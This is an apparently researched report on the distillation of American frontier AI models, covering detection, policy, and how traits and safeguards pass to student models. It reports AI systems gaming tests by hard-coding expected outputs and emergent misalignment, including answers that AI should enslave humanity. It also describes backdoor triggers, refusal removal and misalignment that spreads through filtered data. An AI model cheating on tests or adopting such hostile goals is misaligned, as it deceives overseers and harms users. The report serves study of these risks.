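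In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic saw identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It took these as signs of load balancing, or spreading work across accounts so that none becomes overloaded or conspicuous. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says U.S. agencies describe a similar arrangement at StepFun, which ran its sessions through pools of employee accounts.

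Heavy use of a subscription can also be a sign of copying. Subscriptions have a flat price, and most subscribers use far less than the limit, but a copier gets the most for its money by keeping every account at the limit all day. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore advise providers to compare each account's usage with its subscription and look for individual accounts with the throughput of a large company.

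eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that high-volume business use can produce some of the same signals as copying, so volume alone does not prove it. The agencies say Chinese developers also work around defenses by removing identifying metadata automatically, switching to another route when a provider blocks one, and testing replies for signs of countermeasures.

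### How false alarms arise

In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a two-stage detection system with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Even at that rate, many of the flagged customers could be honest. If π is the share of accounts that belong to copiers, s the share of those accounts that the system catches and f the share of honest accounts that it flags by mistake, then

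share of flagged accounts that are copiers = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a provider has a million accounts and its system catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts.

| Copiers among the million accounts | Copiers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

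The detector is equally accurate in every row, but a larger share of its flags are false when copiers are rarer. Zhou does not specify what the 0.1% false-alarm rate applies to. If it applies to single requests and the errors are independent, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

Combining signals makes copiers much easier to identify. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier. If a repeated prompt template is 50 times as common among copiers as among other customers, seeing one raises the probability of copying from 0.1% to 4.8%. Also finding a shared payment card that is 40 times as common among copiers raises it to 67%, and then finding synchronised timing that is 20 times as common raises it to 98%.

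These invented numbers are valid only if the signals are independent among honest customers, and often they aren't. A university group testing models in a single experiment might use one prompt template, pay with one card and run everything at midnight. Someone should therefore check what a group of accounts is for before the provider bans it.

### What the provider does with a suspect

Anthropic's October measures include gradually reducing a suspect's usage limits, banning accounts, and charging for some malicious requests even when the responses are unusable. Reduced limits are the easiest to reverse after a mistake. The charges are harder to defend, because a customer flagged by mistake would pay for responses they couldn't use.

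The three agencies want providers to alter suspects' answers without telling them, since a suspect who knew could switch accounts. SecureWorld reports that the agencies' suggestions include shallower reasoning, different but still correct lines of reasoning, and changes of style. But the agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes. Providers would then need to know who these people are, and an independent researcher with an ordinary account might get altered answers without knowing it.

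When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, hidden safeguards altered the model's answers to suspected distillation requests. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic apologised (WinBuzzer, 2026). It would now visibly send suspected requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That is fairer to honest customers, but WinBuzzer notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may cause more false alarms while Anthropic improves its detection.

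The blog post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's estimate that its silent interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Because the safeguard was meant to limit Fable's usefulness for developing frontier language models, the affected organisations would probably include a high proportion of AI researchers, who have the most reason to care whether a model is answering normally.

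### Restrictions on access

Providers can also check customers before they send any prompts. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. These programmes are meant for people with little money or no established company behind them, so stricter checks can delay or exclude those people. The checks make each fake account more expensive, but they can't stop a copier from paying a real person to open an account.

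Regional limits stop Chinese AI developers from buying access to Claude directly, but they also push ordinary programmers in China towards the proxy services that copiers use. Whoever runs a proxy can see these programmers' conversations with Claude. Cutting off the proxy also cuts off customers who only wanted to use Claude.

A provider can also restrict its strongest models to selected customers, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.1. Outsiders can't train on answers they never receive, so this protects a model better than any detector, provided those customers are trustworthy. But everyone else loses access to the best model, and the provider loses their business. Copiers can still learn from the models on general sale. Companies may have other reasons to withhold a model, especially its ability to help with cyberattacks, so a limited release isn't necessarily a measure against distillation.

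Some of Anthropic's October restrictions concern hidden reasoning. A feature called "preserved thinking" limits customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which a copier could otherwise try to rewrite so that the model revealed its reasoning. Another change stops older models from reading newer models' reasoning, because a copier could otherwise try to pass that reasoning to an older model with weaker safeguards. Legitimate programs also edit conversations, and Anthropic warns that they may need adjusting if they shorten long sessions, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through.

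Anthropic said its measures had cut the reasoning text that copiers could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The percentages do not show how much weaker the student models would be. In experiments with small models, students sometimes learned as much from rebuilt traces as from full ones. The reported delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is better evidence that safeguards slow copiers down, although the delay may have had other causes.

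### Sharing what each provider sees

A copier that spreads its requests across Claude, GPT and Gemini may not stand out to any one provider. If the companies share information, they can all watch for a payment card or network address that one of them has linked to copying. Anthropic says it shares such technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. The three agencies want this sharing to include aggregators, because an aggregator can see which customer sent a request when the model's owner can't.

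SecureWorld points out that competing AI companies have no established way to share information at the level the agencies want, and that the agencies did not say who should organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have. Companies might reasonably worry about privacy law, or about antitrust law if they all turn away the same customer. An honest customer whom one provider wrongly flags can usually go to another, but a shared list could shut that customer out everywhere. A list would therefore need an appeals process and expiry dates for entries.

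Sharing also helps when a copier blocked by one provider moves on to another. Anthropic has asked other providers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences for this reason. Moonshot reportedly switched to copying Google's and Meta's models, as one would expect if only some companies had strong safeguards.

### Buying other people's conversations

None of these measures works well against a developer that buys conversations other people have already had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that this route remains hard to catch. The requests come from many unrelated people with real tasks, so they share no template or purpose that the provider could detect, and the buyer never contacts the provider.

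Purchased conversations are less useful than running one's own distillation campaign, because the buyer can't choose the questions, ask the teacher to try again or have it grade the student's attempts. But a large collection of real programming sessions could be valuable because it covers problems that customers have. The provider's main option is to find and close the proxy services that save and sell the conversations. It can also sue sellers it can identify, but it may have trouble recovering conversations already sold.

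### What the law covers

Breach of contract is the most obvious claim. The big providers' terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and the three agencies say the campaigns violated those terms. But a contract binds only the parties that agreed to it. If a proxy service opened the accounts, the developer that bought the replies may never have accepted the terms. Even if the provider won, it would have to collect damages from a company with most of its assets in China.

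American courts may also refuse to let a contract replace copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts, partly because X was trying to use its terms of service to control copying of posts it did not own. An AI provider could face a similar objection.

Copyright gives providers little help. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, so an answer written entirely by a model has no copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic also generally assign any rights in the outputs to the customer. In China, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image in 2023, but it gave the right to the person who had chosen the prompts and settings, not to the model's developer.

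Trade secret law is more promising for protecting a model's hidden reasoning than its ordinary answers. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep valuable information secret, and the other side must have obtained it by improper means. The Act treats misrepresentation as improper, but not reverse engineering. A provider that encrypts its model's reasoning can argue that it tried to keep the reasoning secret, and that a copier with fake accounts used misrepresentation. Answers sold to millions of customers are hard to call secret. However, in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court said that taking millions of insurance quotes with a bot could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could make the same argument about millions of answers.

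The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who may use a system does not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The law is therefore poorly suited to cases where a paying customer trains a model on the answers. It is much better suited to cases where someone uses stolen API keys, and perhaps to those where a developer returns under a false name after a provider has banned it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a company liable because it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it in a letter to stop.

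The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, thinks computer-access and trade secret laws are probably inadequate against coordinated, state-affiliated copying on an industrial scale. Companies seem reluctant to test these laws in court, and a source told Caixin Global that they prefer lobbying. Lichtenberg reported in February that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against the companies it accused of copying.

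The government can impose export controls without a provider having to prove its case in court. These controls can limit the chips a follower uses to train its own model, as the November rule on foreign data centres does. Anthropic urged tighter controls in July, citing unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The government can also put a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, so suppliers need a licence to send it controlled American technology. Like chip controls, a listing would hinder training more than the copying of outputs.

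### What Washington has done

The White House's April memorandum on Chinese copying, NSTM-4, previewed steps to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the copiers accountable, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers. The State Department then ordered its diplomats worldwide to draw attention to Chinese companies' alleged theft from American AI laboratories, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University.

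The main bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April. It would direct the government to assess foreign copying of closed American models and publish a list of those responsible. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says listed companies could face the Entity List and blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from doing business with it. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) says the sanctions would draw on a 1977 law on presidential emergency powers.

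FDD Action says the bill would close a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by distilling American models. The bill would punish copying after the fact, so it would close the loophole only if developers feared the punishment enough to stop. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and which does business worldwide, would fear blocking sanctions, but they would also hurt American investors and customers.

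| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4, White House memorandum | Previews help for companies and action against copiers | Issued 23 April 2026 |
| National security memorandum | Requires agencies to form partnerships with companies against distillation | Issued 5 June 2026 |
| H.R. 8283 | Public list of copiers, possible sanctions | House committee approved it 43–0 in April; not law by mid-November |
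| China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670 | Bars federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bars the Defense Department from using many Chinese models and models derived from them | Not law by mid-October |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary federal guidance on preventing distillation | Announced 22 October 2026 |
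| Entity List action over distillation | Licences for controlled American exports to the companies | None by mid-November |

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* dates the committee vote to 22 April, and the bill tracker The Lobby (2026) gives the count. On 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill and the government to use the Entity List. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

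The purchasing bans could reduce what a copier earns from its model, but they also apply to Chinese models made without copying. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) says the AI Cyber Defense Act would direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to write guidance against copying by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes the ordinary sharing of open models.

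Zhou reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, suggested that technical defences at the companies could reduce the need for immediate government action on open models.

### Objections to new rules

Critics find it hypocritical for the leading AI companies to demand protection while facing lawsuits for allegedly training on other people's work without permission. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes these lawsuits, and Lichtenberg mentions a separate case over Anthropic's collection of Reddit content.

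The companies can reply that how someone obtains material matters as well as what they do with it. In the authors' case against Anthropic, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. By the same reasoning, a developer could be at fault for using stolen API keys even if training on the answers were lawful. This reply works against covert campaigns but is much weaker against someone who pays for an account under their own name and trains on the answers. Anthropic is also poorly placed to criticize other people's methods, because it reached a settlement over its own use of pirated books.

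Researchers and open-model developers object that a broad rule would restrict legitimate work. In a letter published in July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions. The Center for Data Innovation supports action but says H.R. 8283 needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

Supporters can answer that the bill is already narrow, because it concerns foreign copying of closed American models. SCSP's test is whether the copying was authorised. That seems workable, but it gives providers a lot of power because they write the terms. If a breach of terms could lead to sanctions, a company could change its terms and make a foreign university's experiment punishable. A law could avoid this by also requiring deception or stolen access, and by exempting published research.

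The Senate's defence bill goes further than SCSP's rule. Zhou says its ban includes models whose training outputs come substantially from a restricted Chinese model, including through distillation. If a company built a product by distilling an Alibaba model as its licence allows, the Defense Department might still have to reject it. The Senate included derived models because a supplier could otherwise change a restricted model slightly and sell it under a new name.

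Beijing has warned that it would answer restrictions with countermeasures. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) shows that the dispute over sanctions was public by July. China could do real damage because it dominates rare earth processing, and manufacturers need rare earths for magnets and electronics.

The bills' sponsors reply that doing nothing is also risky. Representative Pat Harrigan told CyberScoop that China could stay six to 12 months behind American companies for 5% to 10% of the spending, then overtake them when their market faltered. His co-sponsor George Whitesides argued that each month China is delayed gives the United States another month to build safeguards. Harrigan's percentages are his own estimate, and they are too low if they leave out the base model and reinforcement learning, which a copier still has to pay for. Whitesides' argument depends on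 American companies using the extra time for safety.

H.R. 8283 partly addresses both concerns, because it makes copiers eligible for sanctions without requiring the government to impose them. A president could publish the list and hold back the penalties for use in negotiations. That would lower the risk of retaliation, but it would also do less to deter developers who doubted that the government would ever impose the penalties.

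## Which visible traits and safeguards pass to the student

Neither detection nor the law has stopped the copying so far, so it matters what a student model acquires from its teacher besides ability. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of American models, and in September it said outright that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. It published no measurements with either statement. Part of the claim is true by definition, because Anthropic's account bans and the classifiers that block requests work outside the model, so copied text can't reproduce them. It is less clear whether a student learns to refuse harmful requests.

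### Why some traits pass and others don't

Fine-tuning pushes a student only towards the text in its training set. If a share f of the examples shows a trait, the average loss is

L = (1 − f) × L_other + f × L_trait

Writing style appears in almost every reply, so f, the share of replies that show a trait, is close to 1. This is why the LLaMA student of 2023 adopted ChatGPT's habit of answering in lists so completely. Ways of reasoning also appear throughout a set of traces. But a copier who asks only about mathematics and code will rarely see a refusal. If f is zero for refusals, a student that would explain how to make a poison has the same loss as one that would refuse, so nothing in the training favours refusing.

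Opinions and self-description probably follow the same rule. A model mostly takes a political position or names its maker when asked, so the student picks up these traits if the prompts elicit them and the copier doesn't edit the replies.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested how the prompts used in distillation affect whether a student picks up a trait. They trained teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to refuse ordinary requests that contained the meaningless string "tq". Each teacher then answered 3,000 prompts, and a smaller student model from the same family learned from the teacher's text and token probabilities. When none of the prompts contained "tq", the students treated it like any other two-letter string. When 150 of the prompts ended in "tq", the students refused at least 95% of new requests that ended in it. Sixty such prompts were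 too few for the Qwen student.

The trait also passed better when it looked the same each time. When "tq" appeared at random positions in the 150 prompts, the refusal rate was only 16% for Qwen, 47% for Llama and 79% for Gemma.

In one case the students learned a narrower rule than their teachers had. Gemma teachers trained to refuse requests ending in "tq" also refused 44% to 89% of requests with the string in the middle. Their students, which had seen the string only at the end, refused 10% to 14% of those requests. A student can therefore seem to lack a teacher's trait because its training data covered only some of the situations in which the teacher shows that trait.

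A trait can pass to the student without specially planted prompts if ordinary prompts already bring it out. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes a hidden trigger made of several words that are each common in everyday instructions. The full combination was rare, but the behaviour still passed to students, mostly through prompts that contained just one of the words.

### Refusals missing from the data

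Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, distilled a model without showing it any refusals. They collected 25,000 answers to harmless medical questions from Meditron-7B, a medical model, and fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on them for about $12. They then gave harmful requests, such as how to forge a medical licence, to Meditron-7B and to the Llama 3 model before and after fine-tuning, and had a classifier judge the answers.

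| Model | Unsafe answers, 50 handwritten prompts | Unsafe answers, 5,000 generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before training | 46% | 48% |
| Meditron (teacher) | 66% | 49% |
| Llama 3 after training (student) | 86% | 65% |

Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers while safety collapses. But the teacher, Meditron, gave unsafe answers to 66% of the handwritten prompts, so it had few safeguards to pass on. They also report that it refused all but 14% of those prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 66%. The student also didn't imitate Meditron closely. On one of two measures of similarity in meaning, its answers to harmless questions were less like Meditron's than the untrained Llama model's were.

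The study shows that training on harmless medical answers made the student more willing to answer harmful medical questions. In a separate comparison, the unsafe rate was 76% after 5,000 training examples and 86% after 10,000. The study had no second student trained on answers written by doctors, so its results can't separate any effect of Meditron's text from the effect of medical training in general.

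### Fine-tuning that weakens existing safeguards

Many students start with safeguards because followers often build on open models already trained to refuse harmful requests. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, fine-tuned three such models on a public set of harmless instructions with human-written answers. They also trained the distilled versions on token probabilities from a larger model in the same family. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on two tests of harmful requests.

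| Student | Test | Before | Human answers only | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

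Every student became less safe, although nothing in the data was harmful. In three of the six rows, fine-tuning on human answers alone reduced safety slightly more than distillation did, so fine-tuning itself causes much of the loss. The clearest exception is Llama on HarmBench, where distillation added 17 points to the loss.

A likely reason is that safety training comes late and changes the weights only a little, so further training on other material can overwrite it, and the loss on harmless examples doesn't reflect the change. The format of the examples also matters. Chat models use special markers to separate a user's message from the reply, and the students in the table were trained with them. When Budathoki and colleagues distilled without the markers, Qwen's HarmBench score barely changed and Gemma's SORRY-Bench score rose only to 19.2%, but Llama's HarmBench score still rose to 29.8%.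 All three students also improved less at following instructions.

Adding a teacher's refusals to the data doesn't necessarily fix this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students on its replies. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, using GPT-4o to judge their answers. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these test prompts.

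| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's small rise in the third column could be chance, but the other two rises are not. About a third of o1-mini's replies carefully discussed a sensitive subject, such as a controversial piece of history, without giving anything dangerous. A student can easily learn from these replies to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. Training only on short, plain refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, but Gemma still became less safe. All three students lost accuracy on school mathematics whichever set they trained on.

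### Removing safeguards, or adding them

A developer can also remove refusals on purpose. In 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford took training examples that ChatGPT had written for a model called WizardLM, deleted the refusals and moralising replies, and trained an "uncensored" version on the rest. Some developers may remove them unintentionally, because a filter that keeps only correct answers discards refusals too.

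The same control lets a developer add safeguards. In Gudibande's 2023 study, student models built from base models with no safety training wrote less toxic text after learning from ChatGPT's conversations, including some in which ChatGPT declined requests. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, even harmless instructions. Its students learned the safety behaviour but not the habit of refusing harmless requests.

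Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to make the copied safeguards last. Their teacher was a model with 1.7 billion weights whose developers had rewritten harmful material in its pre-training data. They had a more capable student of the same size answer safety-related prompts, and used the teacher's token probabilities to correct it as it wrote. Later fine-tuning on mathematics raised the success rate of attacks on this student by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for a copy that had received only ordinary safety training. Someone copying a closed model couldn't use this method, because it requires the teacher's token probabilities, but could still collect plain refusals as Zhang and colleagues did.

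A developer can also try to repair a finished student. Shubham and colleagues trained small GPT-2 and Qwen students on pairs of statements, such as one about repaying a loan and one about never returning the money, to make the better statement more likely. They protected each model's other abilities by penalizing changes to its predictions for ordinary text. The largest relative gain was modest, with a GPT-2 student's log-odds score for ethical judgement, where lower is better, falling from −3.51 to −3.81. The paper includes no scores for the teachers, so readers can't tell how much of the original weakness came from distillation.

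### When the teacher's outputs contain cheating

A student can learn bad behaviour from its data as well as lose good behaviour, and it may apply what it learns far beyond the examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, including the view that AI should enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

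Flawed code alone doesn't produce the effect, which did not appear when the training data presented the insecure code as educational, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The effect seems to depend on whether the assistant is harming a user who hasn't asked for flaws. A model can fit such examples by learning to write bad code or by becoming generally hostile to users. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites evidence that general hostility gives a lower loss than the narrower change for the same amount of change to the weights.

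This could matter to a company that copies coding sessions. A model that has to make a program pass its tests will sometimes cheat, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. If the company keeps every session in which the tests pass, it keeps the successful cheating too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* also describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on examples of cheating that researchers had filtered to remove anything harmful. A student trained on the copied sessions might therefore misbehave in ways its teacher never did.

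The danger is probably smaller with real copied data. Every answer in Betley's main training set contained insecure code, while most sessions collected from a frontier model should be honest work. Nobody has established what share of cheating would be enough to misalign the student. Good examples also seem to reverse the effect. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made models misaligned by training them on bad answers of one type, such as medical tutoring, then trained them on good answers of one type. The share of misaligned answers usually fell to nearly zero, even when the good answers covered a different task from the bad ones.

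Askin and colleagues also found that misbehaviour spread more easily to new topics than to new tasks. A model that had learned to be a harmful tutor in medicine was likely to be a harmful tutor in sports too, but was less likely to write harmful summaries. If cheating spreads the same way, a student that learned it from coding sessions would be most likely to cheat on other programming work.

### Traits that the student's developer chooses

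Some of a student's traits come from its own developer, even when the teacher writes the training text. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic inferred this from the requests and did not see the training, but it is hard to think of a more likely use for such text.

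If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek chose how its model would behave even though Claude wrote the words, so we could infer little about a student's politics from which model it copied. A developer also shapes the student's behaviour when it filters the replies, as DeepSeek did when it discarded reasoning that mixed languages, and when it decides what to reward in reinforcement learning. Two companies could copy the same teacher's programming skills and end up with models that write similar code but answer questions about Tiananmen Square very differently.

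### What transfers best

The teacher's style transfers most reliably, because nearly every copied reply demonstrates it and even a weak student can reproduce it. Ability can also transfer very well, as DeepSeek's student models showed, but only if the student is strong enough and the data covers the right tasks. Safeguards transfer least reliably, because copiers have little reason to send the prompts that would trigger them. Training on the copied replies can also weaken safeguards the student already had.

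Anthropic's statement therefore fairly describes what happens when someone copies a model only for its abilities, but it is too strong as a general rule, since two of Zhang's three students became safer by copying plain refusals. These experiments mostly used students of 8 billion weights or fewer and tested them right after distillation. A large company can add its own safety training before releasing a model, so how often the released model refuses harmful requests may depend more on that training than on the teacher.

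## Traits passed on through data that does not mention them

Even if a developer searches copied text for opinions, refusals or cheating and deletes what it doesn't want, a student model trained on the remaining text may still pick up its teacher's traits. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model learned to prefer owls from lists of numbers written by a teacher model that preferred owls. They called this subliminal learning, and Nature published their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. The effect mostly failed to appear when teacher and student came from different base models, so it should worry a company that trains on its own models' outputs more than one that copies a competitor's.

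### A preference carried by numbers

In the main experiment, the teacher and the student were copies of the same model. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers and threw out every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned the student on the remaining replies, without the system prompt. They also fine-tuned a control student on numbers from a copy that never had the system prompt.

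Before training, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time. After training on numbers generated by the teacher that favoured owls, it did so more than 60% of the time, while the control student's rate barely changed. Students also picked up traits from code and reasoning traces, though numbers had the strongest effect.

In a more worrying version, Cloud and colleagues created a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, as Betley's team had done with GPT-4o, and had it write numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with none for the original model and under 1% for the controls. The misalignment also passed through reasoning traces, even though the team had kept only correct solutions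 and removed any that a judge model flagged as suspicious.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) got similar results with an open Qwen model of 7 billion weights. After training on numbers, the model named the owl 30.7% of the time on average, up from 1.1%, though the runs varied widely. Training on numbers from a malicious teacher raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 29.5%.

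### Why a small step leads towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that partly explains this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the short proof.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher a small distance ε in some direction d:

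θ_T = θ₀ + εd

For a given input, let J be the matrix of derivatives that tells how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about εJd. The student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, which changes its weights by

Δ = ηε JᵀJd

The inner product of this change with d tells whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

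Δ · d = ηε |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or sideways. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same point with distances. The squared distance to the teacher changes by

|Δ|² − 2ε(Δ · d)

which is negative if Δ · d is positive and the step is small enough.

Suppose a teacher and a student each have only two weights, a and b, which start at zero. A model's liking for owls, its owl score, is 2a + b, and its tendency to write a certain number, its number score, is a + 2b. Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights along the gradient of the owl score, to a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, which also raises its number score to 0.4. The student trains only on the number score. One step with η = 0.1 moves its weights to a = 0.04 and b = 0.08, which raises its owl score to 0.16, although nobody trained it on owls.

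The table repeats the calculation for other links between the two scores. In the last row, a different student copies the teacher from the first row.

| Student | Owl score | Number score | Teacher's number score | Student's owl score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as teacher | 2a + b | a + 2b | 0.4 | +0.16 |
| Same model, scores opposed | 2a + b | a − 3b | −0.1 | +0.01 |
| Same model, scores unconnected | 2a + b | a − 2b | 0 | 0 |
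| Different model | a − b | a + 2b | 0.4 | −0.04 |

When the scores are opposed, liking owls lowers the teacher's number score. The student learns to lower its own number score, which raises its owl score. The two reversals cancel only because both models connect numbers to owls in the same way. The different model connects them differently, and copying the numbers makes it like owls slightly less.

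The theorem covers one small training step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands, and it assumes that the teacher has moved only a little from the starting point it shares with the student. In Zhang and Chen's *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), small networks passed on less of their ability once the teacher had moved too far from that point. The theorem also assumes that the student is trained to match the teacher's numerical outputs, whereas a copier usually trains on sampled and filtered text. Even if the student moves towards the teacher, the change may be too small to affect its behaviour. The theorem does not guarantee transfer between different models, but it does not rule it out.

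*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested this transfer over many training steps, using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher, but learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of test digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

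The student's updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. A bias too small to notice in any one step can therefore add up, at least in a small network.

### How well the result replicates

The effect has been reproduced, but its strength varies by model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment on three open models, each time using a teacher and student built from the same base model. The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral (8 billion weights). The researchers could not explain why the models differed.

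Preferences for politicians passed from teacher to student more strongly than preferences for animals. The Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher that favored Trump named him in about 78%. But students named some animals, including elephants, dogs and tigers, less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favored those animals. Replacing the numbers with chess moves weakened the effect without removing it.

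Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell one animal-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored only 0.53, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A developer who inspected this data would probably find nothing wrong with it.

### Where the signal might be

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to a small set of "divergence tokens", which occur at the rare points in a text where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. When the team left these tokens out of training, most of the transfer disappeared.

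Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. They found that a system prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns nearly the same shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used as training data, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire it when the shift was added to a teacher that had no system prompt.

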